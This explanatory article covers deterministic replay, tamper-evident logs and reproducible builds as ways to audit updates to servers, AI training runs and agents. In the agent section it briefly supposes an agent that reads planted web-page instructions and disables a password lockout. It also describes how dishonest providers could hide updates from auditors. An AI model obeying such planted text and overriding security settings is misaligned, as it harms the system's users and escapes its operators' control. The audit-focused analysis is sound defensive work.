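# Deterministic replay as a check on software and AI model updates

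## How replay is used to check a changed system

Deterministic replay means repeating a recorded computation from the same starting state, with the same inputs, to see whether it gives the recorded result. Programmers have long used it for debugging, because a crash is much easier to explain when they can repeat it at will. It can also be used to check somebody else's account of what they did. The operator of a payment server, a Linux distribution or a language model changes it repeatedly, through patches, new settings or further training, and can provide a list of those changes. Anyone with a copy of the system from before the changes can then make the same changes in the same order and compare the result with the system in use.

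The provider makes and records the changes, and the auditor replays them. The update sequence is the ordered list of changes that leads from the starting state to the present one. A hidden change is one that affected the system but the provider left out of the declared sequence or described wrongly.

### States, updates and nondeterministic inputs

Write S(0) for the starting state, u(i) for the i-th update and S(i) for the state after it. The update alone rarely settles the result. The clock, the timing of threads, random numbers and replies from other machines can all influence a computation and can all differ between runs. These are nondeterministic inputs, and e(i) stands for the ones that affect step i. So

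S(i) = F(S(i−1), u(i), e(i))

where F is whatever carries out the update: a processor, a compiler, a training program. An auditor who holds S(0), every u(i), every e(i) and a working copy of F can compute S(1), then S(2), and so on to the end, without touching the provider's machine.

The idea behind replay is older than its use in audits. Schneider (1990), in *Replication Management using the State Machine Approach*, wanted to keep a service running when some of its computers fail. He defined a state machine as a system whose outputs depend only on which requests it handles and in what order, not on time or anything else around it. Copies that start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order must therefore produce the same output, so a majority vote masks a faulty copy. Replay relies on the same property but runs the copies at different times.

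Schneider also describes a program that fails his definition. It reads a sensor and adjusts an actuator in a loop, and its output depends on how fast the loop runs. He fixes this by having a separate client read the sensor and pass the value in a request. Recording e(i) likewise turns an influence that could have differed into a recorded input.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck*, a framework for verifying training runs in science, that two honest neural network training runs with different random starting weights end at different and equally valid weights. A verifier therefore can't check a run by retraining the model from new random weights and comparing the results. However, the verifier can check short stretches of the run by starting from a saved state and repeating a few steps with the exact batches of examples. This reproduces the recorded weights, apart from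 small rounding differences.

The state has to be complete too. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, study a client who pays a contractor to fine-tune a language model, that is, to train an existing model further. They write each training step in just this form: S(i−1) and a batch of data go in, S(i) comes out. Besides the trainable weights, their state holds two running averages that the optimizer keeps, its step counters, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the place reached in the dataset. A checkpoint with only the weights in it looks like the whole model, but training resumed from it can go somewhere else. (Xia and colleagues put the random number generator inside S, where another auditor might put its draws in e. Either works, as long as the record has them somewhere.)

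### Comparing states by their hashes

A state may run to many gigabytes, so auditors usually compare hashes instead. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that in practice changes whenever the data changes. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) specifies functions that reduce data of almost any length to between 160 and 512 bits, and for which finding two messages with the same hash is computationally infeasible. Finding such a pair can become feasible later. According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), SHA-1, the 160-bit function in that standard, was a reasonable choice in 1995, but by 2017 researchers could produce two messages with the same hash.

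A commitment is a published hash that binds someone to data before anyone checks the data. A provider who has published the hash of S(5) cannot later substitute a different S(5) that matches it. The commitment does not show that the data are true. If a contractor invents a training record and publishes its hash, the hash will still verify. Xia and colleagues therefore stress that a valid hash certifies neither that the computation took place nor what happened before the checkpoint.

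To commit to many records with one short value, the provider can build a Merkle tree. It hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* gives the example of a tree of 16 records, numbered from 0. To prove that record 9 is in the tree, the provider gives the auditor the record and four hashes: those covering record 8, records 10 and 11, records 12 to 15, and records 0 to 7. The auditor hashes record 9, combines the result with the four hashes one after another, and checks that the final hash matches the root. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach built a variant for a log of 80 million events and could prove that any one event was in it with about 3 KB of data, while a plain chain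 of hashes might need 800 MB.

Since a single changed bit gives an unrelated hash, all this works only if an honest rerun reproduces the state exactly. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, a report on a language model whose training steps outsiders can replay, separate two properties that people often confuse. Determinism means that the same computation gives the same result every time on the same machine and software. Bitwise reproducibility means that it gives identical bits on different machines, say a processor and a graphics chip, or two models of graphics chip. A training run can be fully deterministic on its own hardware and still disagree with an honest rerun elsewhere, because different chips add and round numbers in different orders. An auditor with the provider's exact hardware and software can live with determinism. Anyone else needs bitwise reproducibility, or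 has to accept a near match. (For software compiled from source the corresponding demand is a reproducible build, in which the same source, tools and instructions always produce identical files.)

### A setting that starts at 4

Suppose the whole state is one number, the count of wrong passwords a server allows before it locks an account. It starts at 4. Update A sets it to 10, and update B doubles it. A hidden update, H, sets it to 99.

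| Updates, in order | Values of the setting |
|---|---|
| A, B | 4 → 10 → 20 |
| B, A | 4 → 8 → 10 |
| H, A, B | 4 → 99 → 10 → 20 |
| A, H, B | 4 → 10 → 99 → 198 |

The order of A and B matters, so a provider who swaps them in the declared list will fail the replay. Some other pairs of requests commute, which Schneider defines as giving the same outputs and the same final state in either order. Adding 3 and adding 5 would commute, for example, so the final value could not show which came first.

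In the run where H comes before A, the provider declares only A and B. The auditor starts from 4, applies both and gets 20, the same value as on the server, so the hashes match. But for some time, perhaps an hour or a month, anyone guessing passwords had 99 tries per account. The final state doesn't show this because A overwrites the earlier value. If the provider had made the hidden change between A and B, B would have doubled the 99 and the replay would have failed. Whether end states expose a hidden change therefore depends on what later updates do to it.

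Comparing the state after every recorded update can still miss an update left out of the record, because the provider writes the record. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), on auditing systems that learn by trial and reward, describes a ledger with a hash of the model before and after each training step. An accurate ledger would reveal H even without an entry for it, because the entry for A would begin with the hash of 99, while the last declared state was 4. But the provider can enter the hash of 4 as the state before A. An auditor who replays A from 4 will get 10, since A gives 10 from any state, and B then gives 20. Every hash in the false ledger therefore matches the replay. Comparing more often doesn't help, because the ledger has no entry for the moment when the state was 99.

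Overwriting a setting discards its old value, but each training step adjusts the existing weights, so the effect of a stray step normally carries forward, as in the last row of the table. *The Measure of Deception* (2025), a mathematical study of forged training data, raises the possibility of an adversary who perturbs training and later repairs it to return to the original path, but leaves the analysis to future work. More simply, a provider with a saved checkpoint can load altered weights, serve them to users for a week and then reload the old ones.

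The provider could also leave an update in the list but lie about its contents, such as which data the model learned from. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) argues that two datasets with no examples in common can produce the same weights, up to small errors at each step, so the weights do not establish which dataset the provider used. In practice this lie is harder to sustain than an omission, because an auditor can replay a false entry but not a missing one. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) tested the existing methods for finding substitute data and compared their errors with the noise of honest reruns. The errors were often several orders of magnitude larger than that noise, so an auditor who replays the step and compares the weights within a tight tolerance will notice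 them.

### What kind of evidence each claim needs

Concluding from a matching replay that the system is as declared combines three claims: that the output follows from the inputs, that the list of updates is complete and in order, and that the output is what is now running. Any of them can be false while the others hold. The provider may have made an arithmetic error in B, left out H, or shown the auditor a file containing 20 while the server runs on 500.

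Replay tests whether the output follows from the inputs. The auditor needs the updates, the nondeterministic inputs, a trustworthy copy of F and a starting state that can be trusted without relying on the provider. The starting state is easy to get wrong. In the run A, H, B, an auditor who starts from the provider's saved state of 99 and replays only B gets 198, which matches the record. Xia and colleagues make the same point about training, where every step after a corrupted one can still be computed correctly from the step before it.

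Checking that a record is complete requires evidence from outside it. *Accountable Virtual Machines*, by Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, describes how a customer can audit software on a machine that someone else controls. The audit checks which messages the machine really sent and received, and whether a correct copy of the software could have behaved that way. Replay can answer only the second question. The paper warns that the machine could record false information "in such a way that the replay looks correct". To prevent this, everyone who exchanges messages with the machine keeps a signed hash of its log as it stood at the time. If the provider later drops or reorders an entry covered by one of these hashes, the log no longer matches that hash. *The Efficient Server Audit Problem, Deduplicated Re-execution, and the Web* (2017) also treats the recorder as untrusted, and gives the auditor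 a separate trace of the server's inputs and outputs. These methods provide strong evidence about messages, but they can reveal H only if H changed a message, for example by letting through a fiftieth wrong password that a correct server would have refused.

Tamper-evident logs help establish the order of events and detect later deletions, but they protect only what somebody entered. Crosby and Wallach count insiders who "perform unlogged activities" among the threats to a logging system, and their guarantee begins only once a client has correctly inserted an event. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), which describes a scheme for recording what AI agents do, explicitly assumes that the record is complete and, separately, that each step declares all its inputs. The cryptography guarantees neither. The scheme supports completeness by controlling access. Only one component holds the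 credentials to make lasting changes, and it must obtain a sealed log entry before each change takes effect. In the example, nobody could have set the value to 99 without leaving an entry. This protection depends on keeping the credentials secure, because someone with a leaked administrator password could make changes without logging them.

To check a claim about what is running now, someone has to examine the machine in use. A replay produces a state on the auditor's own computer, and nothing in it connects that state to the server that answers customers. Attestation can supply that link. An attestation is a signed statement, often from the hardware itself, of which software a machine has loaded or run. It doesn't replace the other evidence, because, as Rhodes and Kang observe, an attested enclave (a protected area of a processor whose code outsiders can verify) can still take a series of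 actions that nobody authorized. Its usefulness also depends on when it is requested. An attestation that covered the password setting would give the value as 20 today, and would reveal the period at 99 only if someone had requested one during that period.

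## Recording a running program and replaying it

The password server's state was a single number that changed only when somebody updated it. A running program may change its memory billions of times a second, far too often to save every change. But nearly all of these changes follow from the program's code and what was already in memory. A second copy of the program can recompute them, so a recorder only has to save the rest.

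### What the recorder saves

*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a free Linux debugging tool that began at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. rr draws a boundary with the application inside and the kernel, the core of the operating system, outside. Everything inside the boundary runs again during replay, so the recorder saves whatever comes in from outside, plus anything inside that could differ between runs. ReVirt, a 2002 system for investigating break-ins, draws a wider boundary. It puts a whole operating system and its applications inside a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and records from outside that machine, so an intruder who takes over the operating system still can't easily reach the log.

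Suppose a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, to read 100 bytes from a network connection. rr pauses the program at the call, lets the kernel carry it out, pauses the program again when the call returns, and copies the 100 bytes and the return value into the log. On replay, rr runs the program up to the same call, skips it, and writes the logged bytes into memory, so the program doesn't need a network connection. To do this, rr needs a list of which parts of memory each system call can change, and O'Callahan and colleagues report that keeping this list up to date takes a lot of work.

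Many clock readings and random numbers arrive through system calls too. Some programs read the processor's time counter directly, using one instruction, without going through the kernel. rr sets the processor to stop the program at each such read, then supplies and logs a value. If a program computes its random numbers from a starting value, or seed, the log only has to contain the seed.

Drawing the boundary around more of the system leaves less to record. ReVirt does not log what the virtual machine reads from its own disk, because the replay starts from a copy of that disk and repeats every write to it. It doesn't need to log output either, since the replay produces it again. It does log keystrokes, network packets and clock readings.

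### Interrupting at the same instruction

For some inputs, the timing matters as much as the content. A timer or a signal can interrupt a program between any two instructions. If a loop keeps adding 1 to a variable and a signal makes the program print it, the printed number depends on exactly when the signal came. The same instructions take slightly different amounts of time on each run, so clock time isn't precise enough to reproduce that moment, and recorders instead measure how far the program has run.

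O'Callahan and colleagues knew of no x86 processor whose instruction counter was reliable enough to identify a point in a program's run. For example, when an instruction needs data that is not yet in memory, the processor restarts it and counts it twice, and whether this happens depends on the rest of the system. On the Intel processors of the time, they found only one counter they could use. It counts completed conditional branches, the points where a program can take either of two paths. Several instructions can run between one branch and the next, so rr also saves the processor's registers, including the address of the next instruction.

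For each interrupt, ReVirt saves the address the program had reached and the number of branches since the last interrupt. An instruction that copies a block of memory can be interrupted partway through without changing either value, so ReVirt also saves the register that holds the number of repetitions left. If the original interrupt came after 1,000,000 branches, the replay runs at full speed until 128 branches before that point. ReVirt stops it early because the processor responds to its branch counter after a short delay and could overshoot. ReVirt then sets a breakpoint at the recorded address, checks the branch count each time the program reaches it, and delivers the interrupt when the count is 1,000,000. In one test, which involved starting a desktop and compiling two applications, the replay never deviated from the original run through 15 million system calls and 55,000 virtual interrupts.

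The same method reproduces thread scheduling on a single core. rr runs one thread at a time and treats each forced switch to another thread as an interrupt at a recorded point. In ReVirt, the scheduler runs inside the virtual machine, so it makes the same thread switches when the timer interrupts arrive at the same instructions.

### Several cores sharing memory

On several cores, threads run at the same time. Suppose a counter in shared memory is at 7 and two threads each add 1 to it. If one finishes before the other starts, the counter ends at 9. If both read the 7 before either writes, it ends at 8. Neither thread made a system call and no interrupt arrived, so the log doesn't distinguish the two outcomes. To reproduce the right one, the recorder has to capture the order in which the threads accessed the counter, but logging every memory access would be very slow.

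In the blog post *A Couple Of Papers About Commodity Multicore Record And Replay*, O'Callahan (2017) called efficient multicore record and replay on ordinary hardware "a holy-grail research problem". He thought DoublePlay was one of the two best attempts so far, but put its minimum overhead at 100% for parallel programs that scale well. rr avoids the problem by giving up parallel execution.

*Transparent Mutable Replay for Multicore Debugging and Patch Validation* (Viennot, Nair and Nieh, 2013) describes a recorder that logs less by tracking memory in pages instead of single locations. One thread at a time owns a page and may write to it freely, so the recorder only has to log when the page changes owner. Recording slowed nine applications, including the Apache web server and the MySQL database, by 2% to 10% on multicore machines. It might slow a program more if its threads keep writing to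 the same page, because the page would change owner much more often.

### What recording costs

The table gives some measured overheads. The baseline for ReVirt is the same virtual machine without logging, and for rr it is the program running normally. The rr log sizes are per-second rates scaled up to a full day.

| Recorder and workload | Running time while recording (1 = baseline) | Log per day |
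|---|---|---|
| ReVirt, compiling the Linux kernel | 1.08 | 0.08 GB |
| ReVirt, web server benchmark | 1.04 | 1.4 GB |
| rr, Firefox form tests | 1.49 | 68 GB |
| rr, JavaScript benchmark | 1.79 | 7 GB |
| rr, compiling with eight parallel jobs | 7.85 | 1,370 GB |

The virtual machine has a cost of its own: it made the kernel compilation 58% slower even before ReVirt logged anything. rr did badly on compilation largely because it forced eight parallel jobs onto one core, which alone made them take 3.4 times as long. The job also started 2,430 mostly short-lived processes, and rr's main speed-up takes effect only after a process has loaded a special library. The two compilations also show how much the boundary matters. Source files on ReVirt's virtual disk are part of the starting state, while for rr they are input from outside. (The computers were some fifteen years apart, so the comparison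 is rough.)

### Auditing someone else's machine by replay

rr is for people debugging their own software, and O'Callahan and colleagues assume that the recorded program won't try to subvert the recording. An auditor can't assume this about a provider. Haeberlen and colleagues designed their accountable virtual machines for this case. Besides the signed hashes that other parties keep of the machine's log, the auditor has a reference image, a trusted copy of the operating system and software that the machine is supposed to run.

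The auditor downloads a stretch of the log, checks it against the signed hashes, and gets the machine's state at the start of that stretch. The auditor then replays the stretch on the reference image, feeding in the logged inputs and comparing the outputs with those in the log. If the replay sends a message that isn't in the log, or reads its inputs in a different order, the audit fails. Anyone else with the same log, hashes and image can repeat the check and get the same result.

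The auditor doesn't have to trust the recorder. The signed hashes expose falsified messages, and if the messages are genuine but the reference software could never have sent them, the replay will fail no matter what interrupts and clock readings the recorder logs.

Haeberlen and colleagues tested this on cheating in Counter-Strike, an online shooting game. They examined 26 cheats from internet forums, and every one had to be installed inside the virtual machine, where it would make the replay diverge. Four would be detectable however they were written, because they make the game do something impossible, such as fire more shots than the player has bullets. The researchers also ran four cheats in real games, and the cheaters failed their audits while the honest players passed.

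The game's frame rate fell by 13%, from 158 to 137 frames a second, mostly because of replay recording rather than the signatures and hashes. The log took up 148 MB per hour after compression. Replaying a 37-minute log took 33 minutes, since replay skips idle time. With its default frame-rate limit on, however, the game waited between frames by reading the clock over and over. Each reading was a nondeterministic input that had to be recorded, so the log grew 18 times as fast. Delaying repeated clock readings by up to 5 milliseconds fixed this.

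To save time, an auditor can replay only some stretches of the log, starting from saved snapshots. In a trial with a database server, the work was roughly proportional to the length checked, plus a fixed amount for fetching each snapshot. But if a fault in an unchecked stretch altered the state, the next snapshot is a bad starting state, like the saved 99 in the password example.

The most important limitation for checking updates is that replay does not flag software installed while the recorder is running. If the reference image lets a player download and install a cheat, the log records the download as an input, the replay installs the cheat too, and the audit passes. Haeberlen and colleagues prevented this by disabling installation during games. A server that receives patches can't disable installation permanently, and declared and malicious patches both replay without a discrepancy.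 The auditor therefore has to find the installations in the log and compare them with the declared update sequence. A break-in through a bug in the reference software also replays without a discrepancy.

Inputs that don't come over the network are another weak point, since nobody else holds a signed record of them. A player could run an aiming program on a second computer and feed its movements in through the USB port, and they would look to the auditor like the player's own. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest keyboards that sign each keystroke.

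### Checking a server without repeating every request

A customer who rents a server usually has less computing power than the provider, so replaying everything may not be practical. Tan, Yu and colleagues reduce the work in *The Efficient Server Audit Problem, Deduplicated Re-execution, and the Web* by replaying similar requests together. The server labels requests that took the same path through the program, and the auditor runs each group as one. An instruction runs once if its inputs are the same for every request in the group, and otherwise runs separately for each request. The auditor doesn't have to trust the labels, because wrongly grouped requests will take different paths during the replay and the audit will fail.

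Web pages suit this method because different users see much the same thing. The researchers replayed 20,000 requests to MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. The requests fell into 527 groups, and in every group more than 95% of the instructions needed to run only once. For MediaWiki and two other applications, the audit used between a tenth and a fifth of the processor time the server had spent on the original requests. The server used 5% to 9% more processor time and could handle 11% to 18% fewer requests per second. The auditor also has to store a copy of the database between audits.

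Database reads are harder for the auditor to replay. Tan and colleagues make the auditor take each value from the latest earlier write in the log, and accept a write only if the replayed program makes it too. If the auditor instead used the logged result of each read, as a debugger would, a dishonest server could accept a fiftieth wrong password and log that it had read a lockout limit of 99. The replay would then produce the same wrong answer, and the auditor would approve it. Under Tan and colleagues' rules, the replay uses 99 only if an earlier request really set the limit to 99. If somebody changed the database without going through the program, the audit will fail as soon as the change affects an answer.

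The auditor still depends on the server for clock readings and similar values. The audit checks that these are plausible, for example that time never runs backwards, but the researchers could not prove that such checks are enough. The server also chooses the order in which it handles requests that arrive together. A server running a lottery can hold several entries back, draw the random number, and then order the entries so that a friend wins, and every step will still replay correctly.

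### Replaying old work on a patched program

Replay can also test an update before anyone installs it. Organizations often put off security patches for fear of breaking something. *Feasibility of Mutable Replay for Automated Regression Testing of Security Updates*, by Kravets and Tsafrir, proposes replaying the same recorded work before and after the patch and comparing the behavior, while allowing for differences the patch is supposed to make.

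Ordinary replay can't run a patched program against an old recording. A patch changes the instructions, so the recorded branch counts no longer point to the right places, and even one extra line of logging adds a system call for which the log has no result. DORA, built by Viennot and colleagues, doesn't rely on exact counts and delivers signals only at recognizable points such as system calls. When the patched program makes a call that doesn't match the next one in the log, DORA tests several explanations, including that the call is new or that the patch removed the calls before it. It tries the most promising explanation first and looks for the run that differs least from the original. If the original program printed the time on the screen and the new version writes it to a file, DORA carries out the new call to open the file but still returns the recorded time for the clock call.

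No method can guarantee finding the closest run in general, since a patch might add an endless loop and no method can always detect one. DORA still works because most patches are small. The researchers recorded failures, mostly attacks, on eight unpatched applications and replayed them on patched versions to confirm that each patch worked. They also replayed ordinary work and compared the two logs for unexpected changes. In another test, all replays of recorded work succeeded across 15 releases (3 of Apache and 12 of the Redis database) with thousands of changed lines. The oldest Apache version they could start from was 2.2.19. A recording made with 2.2.18 failed to replay on later versions because changes to a core library had moved data in shared memory.

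The operator gets a list of differences to compare with the patch's description. If a patch is meant to fix how the program handles one kind of request but also opens a network connection during ordinary requests, the list will include the extra calls. The list covers only behavior that the recorded work triggered. A back door that opens for one secret password won't change the replay unless somebody typed that password during the recording. A correct patch can also fail this check. Viennot and colleagues give the example of an attack that added a record to a database. Once the patch blocks the attack, every later record gets a different number, and the replay no longer matches the log.

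### Updates written or installed by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, such as a file editor or a command line, and reads their output. If an operator runs an agent twice on the same login bug, it may change a setting the first time and rewrite a function the second, and both fixes may work. A different patch on the second run is therefore not evidence that the record of the first run is false.

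*Causal Agent Replay* (2026), on tracing the causes of agents' failures, treats the model call as a nondeterministic input and logs its output, so that the ordinary software around the model can run again from the log. Temperature 0 removes deliberate randomness from the choice of words, but a hosted model's output still varies, partly because rounding depends on how many requests the hardware processes together. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed did replay exactly. *PACE* (2026), on restricting what agents may do with their tools, also stores the model's outputs as replay inputs. Its replay succeeds only if every deterministic field matches, including each decision to allow or block an action. It can also call the model again, but it reports the result separately as a nondeterministic replication.

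Model outputs aren't the only thing the log needs. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), on debugging groups of cooperating agents, makes its replay guarantee depend on four conditions:

- The task, starting state, code and configuration stay the same.
- The software around the models is deterministic.
- The log has every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the state.
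- Before the replay uses a logged result, it checks that it has reached the same position and is making the same request.

The last condition prevents the replay from answering one request with the result logged for another. This mismatch can arise when someone reruns the model against logged tool results, because the agent may make a request that it didn't make in the recorded run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore calls for an explicit rule for requests with no match in the log. It also warns that recording a seed doesn't ensure that a remote service will return the same output again.

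Recording an agent takes little time compared with running it. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) measured 23 microseconds per recorded exchange, or 0.008% of an assumed 300-millisecond model call. A full replay made no model calls and gave bit-identical results 20 times in a row. Their tool can also replay part of a run from the log while new code handles the rest, which extends the previous section's patch testing to agents. On six recorded failures, these tests failed with the faulty code and passed with corrected code and with harmless changes. The model responses were simulated, so the experiment tested the replay software rather than a live agent.

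Replays of real agent runs have been less exact. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the unchanged code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for testing agents. They compared the printed output, the database changes and the test results. With the declared settings, 42 of the 71 runs matched. When they also reset the random number generator before each interaction, 68 did. When they compared only the database changes and test results, the reset added only four matches, so most of the 26 extra matches came from printed output. In one pair of replays, the same request got the same response but changed the database differently. Giving both replays the same random numbers from that point on removed the difference. An auditor who compared only the responses would have missed the database difference, so a replay of an agent's update should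 compare the state the tools leave behind as well as what they return.

Suppose an agent reads a web page with instructions planted in it and then turns off the lockout on the password server. The log contains the page, the model's output and the command that changed the setting. Replay can confirm that this output, passed through this software, turns off the lockout, but it can't explain why the model wrote it. If the same version of the model is still available, the auditor could send it the same text a hundred times, with and without the planted instructions, and count how often it turns off the lockout. This would give good evidence of what the model tends to do, but it would not establish why the model turned off the lockout on that occasion.

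The replay doesn't even show that the output came from the model. An employee could type the command and log it as the agent's work, and it would replay the same way. As with the forged mouse movements in Counter-Strike, the auditor would need a record from someone other than the operator, such as a copy of each response signed by the company that hosts the model.

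## Rebuilding software from source to identical bits

Most updates to ordinary software reach a machine as compiled files. To raise the password server's lockout limit from 4 to 10, a developer changes one line of source code, and a compiler turns the whole program into machine instructions. Reviewers read the source, but almost nobody reads the machine instructions that the operator installs. Somebody could have changed the program during or after compilation.

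An auditor can look for such a change by repeating the compilation. In the earlier notation, F is now the compiler and the other build tools, u(i) is the change to the source, and e(i) is anything else that affects the output, such as the clock. If the build is reproducible, the auditor's file will be identical to the published one. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) describes how users can then wait until several independent builders have produced the same file before installing it, so an attacker has to compromise all of the builders instead of one.

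### Going through a build

Malka and colleagues studied Nix, a tool that builds and installs software from recipes. A Nix recipe has to declare everything that goes into a package, which makes it a convenient example. A reproducible build goes roughly as follows:

1. Fix the source. The recipe for version 3.2.1 of htop, a program that lists what is running on a computer, includes the hash of the source code, so Nix will reject an altered copy.
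2. Fix the dependencies and tools. The recipe also names the libraries and build tools. Nix stores the finished package in a directory named after a hash of all these inputs, so a package built with another compiler version goes in another directory.
3. Fix the environment. Nix runs the build in a sandbox, where it can't use software that the recipe doesn't declare, even if that software is on the machine.
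4. Build the package on two machines that different people control.
5. Compare the hashes of the results.
6. If the hashes differ, compare the files themselves and find the cause.

The second step requires the old tools as well as their version numbers. In August 2025, a rebuild of an Arch Linux package stopped because it needed a version of the packaging tools that the distribution's archive didn't have. *Rebuild packages build with non repository devtools* (van der Waa, 2025) lists the packages that Arch had to build again for this reason. Nobody else could check the published files of these packages, though the files may have been good.

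Most users won't rebuild their own software, so they depend on rebuilders, independent parties that compile published software from source and compare the result with the official files. ArchWiki's *rebuilderd* describes a program that repeats the build of each Arch Linux package in an identical environment and checks whether the package comes out the same. According to the page, a failed rebuild doesn't necessarily mean that the package is malicious.

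### Why honest builds disagree

Most of the causes are mundane. The table lists the common ones, with the usual remedies.

| Cause | How it gets into the file | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build writes today's date into a version string or an archive | Set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a fixed time that build tools use instead of the clock |
| File order | The disk lists files in a different order, and the tool packs them in that order | Sort the list first |
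| Paths | The program contains the name of the directory where somebody built it | Build in the same directory, or replace the name with a fixed one |
| Locale and time zone | Language settings change how the build sorts words or writes dates | Use one standard locale and time zone |
| Random hash seeds | Some languages store table entries in an order that changes with each run | Fix the seed, or sort the entries before writing them |
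| Parallelism | Jobs finish in a different order and the build joins their results as they arrive | Join the results in a fixed order |
| Machine details | The build records the kernel version, the number of cores or a random build ID | Leave them out, or compute the ID from the contents |
| Embedded signatures | The publisher signs the file with a private key that the rebuilder doesn't have | Keep the signature in a separate file, or copy it onto the rebuilt file and see whether it is still valid |

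SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH is an environment variable, a named setting that programs can read when they start. It contains a time, written as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and packagers usually set it to the time of the last change to the source. Two builds of the same version made a year apart will then contain the same date. The variable only helps if the build tools read it, and a script that reads the system clock directly will still write the date of the build.

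A hash comparison shows only that two files differ, so auditors need another tool to find the difference. *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) describes diffoscope, which unpacks two files layer by layer and compares the contents with tools suited to each format. If two Java archives should be identical but aren't, diffoscope can search them and their compiled classes and show that one has a timestamp from Tuesday and the other from Wednesday. A companion tool, strip-nondeterminism, removes details such as timestamps from an archive after the build.

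Making a build exactly reproducible avoids having to prove that the remaining differences are harmless. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a dissertation on checking compilers, Wheeler (2009) accepts in principle that harmless differences can be ignored. But he warns that proving a difference doesn't affect a program's behavior can be extremely difficult when an adversary may have put it there. For example, a timestamp field could contain a signal for other code to act on.

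Developers can find hidden assumptions before they cause a mismatch by building a package twice in deliberately different conditions. The tool reprotest changes conditions such as the time zone, user ID, locale, hostname and file order. In *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems*, Benedetti, Solarin and colleagues used it on 4,000 packages from each of six ecosystems (collections of packages built around programming languages). They varied the time, time zone, locale, file order, kernel version and umask (the setting that decides who may read or change a new file).

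ArchWiki lists variation tests separately from the test a rebuilder does. A rebuilder compares an official package with a new build made in the same environment, which tests whether the provider's file came from the declared source. A variation test compares two new builds with each other. It can show that a package builds identically under different conditions, but it can't detect tampering in the official file because that file isn't part of the comparison. A package can fail the variation test and still pass the rebuilder's if the rebuilder copies the original conditions closely enough.

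### Results from Arch Linux and NixOS

Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025) set up their own rebuilder for Arch Linux and found a security-relevant packaging fault that nobody had noticed. It affected 16 packages related to Certbot, a program that installs the certificates websites use for encrypted connections.

Arch Linux's *[certbot] Issue with .BUILDINFO in recent versions* (2023) suggests how it happened. Each Arch package contains a file called .BUILDINFO, which records how the package was built. The Certbot recipes set their version number with a function that ran during the build, and this apparently changed the recipe after the build tool had written the record. One commenter proposed that the tool should stop when this happens, while another thought the packages were at fault. Repackaging fixed the problem. Nobody had attacked Certbot, but an auditor relies on this record to repeat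 the build, and for these packages using it didn't reproduce the official file.

Arch Linux's *Reproducible status* listed 12,716 good packages, 2,026 bad ones and 1 unknown across the whole distribution, making 86.3% reproducible. In the core repository, which has the most basic packages, the figure was 95.5%.

Malka and colleagues did a much larger test on nixpkgs, the package collection behind the Linux distribution NixOS. They took 17 snapshots of the collection, about four months apart, from July 2017 to April 2023. Between June and October 2024, they rebuilt the packages in each snapshot and compared the results with the files the project had originally published. They ran 709,816 builds, totaling 14,296 hours of build time.

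More than 99% of the packages still compiled. Apart from a drop in 2020, between 69% and 91% came out identical, and the share rose over time. About 9.4% of the more than 70,000 packages in the latest snapshot didn't match, so anyone trying to rule out tampering would have had over 6,000 mismatches to explain.

The researchers searched diffoscope's output for known causes. They had rebuilt all the packages in 2024, and none of the project's original builds were from that year, so they could find embedded dates by looking for "2024" in the new files. Dates turned up in 14.8% of the packages they analyzed. Environment variables and build IDs accounted for 2.2% each, and details of the machine's operating system for 1.3%. Nix caused some of the environment variable mismatches because it sets one variable to the number of available cores, and some builds copy it into their output. Together, the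 four causes explained only 19.7% of the mismatching packages, so someone would have to read the differences to explain the rest.

One change to a tool can also make thousands of builds unreproducible at once. In June 2020 the share of reproducible Python packages fell by almost 90 percentage points, to 6%, because an update to pip, Python's package installer, had changed how it compiled Python files. A tampered package would have been hard to detect by rebuilding it then, because so many untampered packages also failed to match. By April 2023 the share had reached 98%.

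Packages mostly become reproducible by accident. Malka and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen changes that had made a package reproducible and found no mention of reproducibility in 93 of them. Most of these changes were routine updates. NixOS monitors only the packages on two of its installation images, and consistently reports that more than 95% of them are reproducible. The study found that the results for the smaller image did not indicate how reproducible the rest of the collection was.

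A program that rebuilds identically can later stop doing so, because compilers and libraries keep changing. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) examines why some apps in F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, once rebuilt identically but later fail the check or no longer build at all. This was less of a problem in Nix, where the old tools stay available. Outside the 2020 drop, only 0.6% of packages became unreproducible between one snapshot and the next.

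High reproducibility rates protect users only if their machines check the results. Malka and colleagues call for signed hashes from each independent builder, stores of ready-built files, and package managers that refuse a file if the builders' hashes for it don't match. They write that, with few exceptions, this infrastructure does not exist yet.

### A back door added on the build server

Rebuilding software from source can detect attacks like the one on SolarWinds, which came to light in December 2020. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. Intruders installed malware on the company's build server. When the compiler started building Orion, the malware replaced one source file with a version containing a back door, then restored the original after the compiler finished. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it to customers as a routine update.

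Reviewing the source repository wouldn't have revealed the SolarWinds back door, because the intruders hadn't changed the repository. The official file's signature was valid, but it showed only that the file came from SolarWinds. A compiler on a clean machine elsewhere would have read the original source file and produced a program without the back door, so the program's hash would have differed from the official file's.

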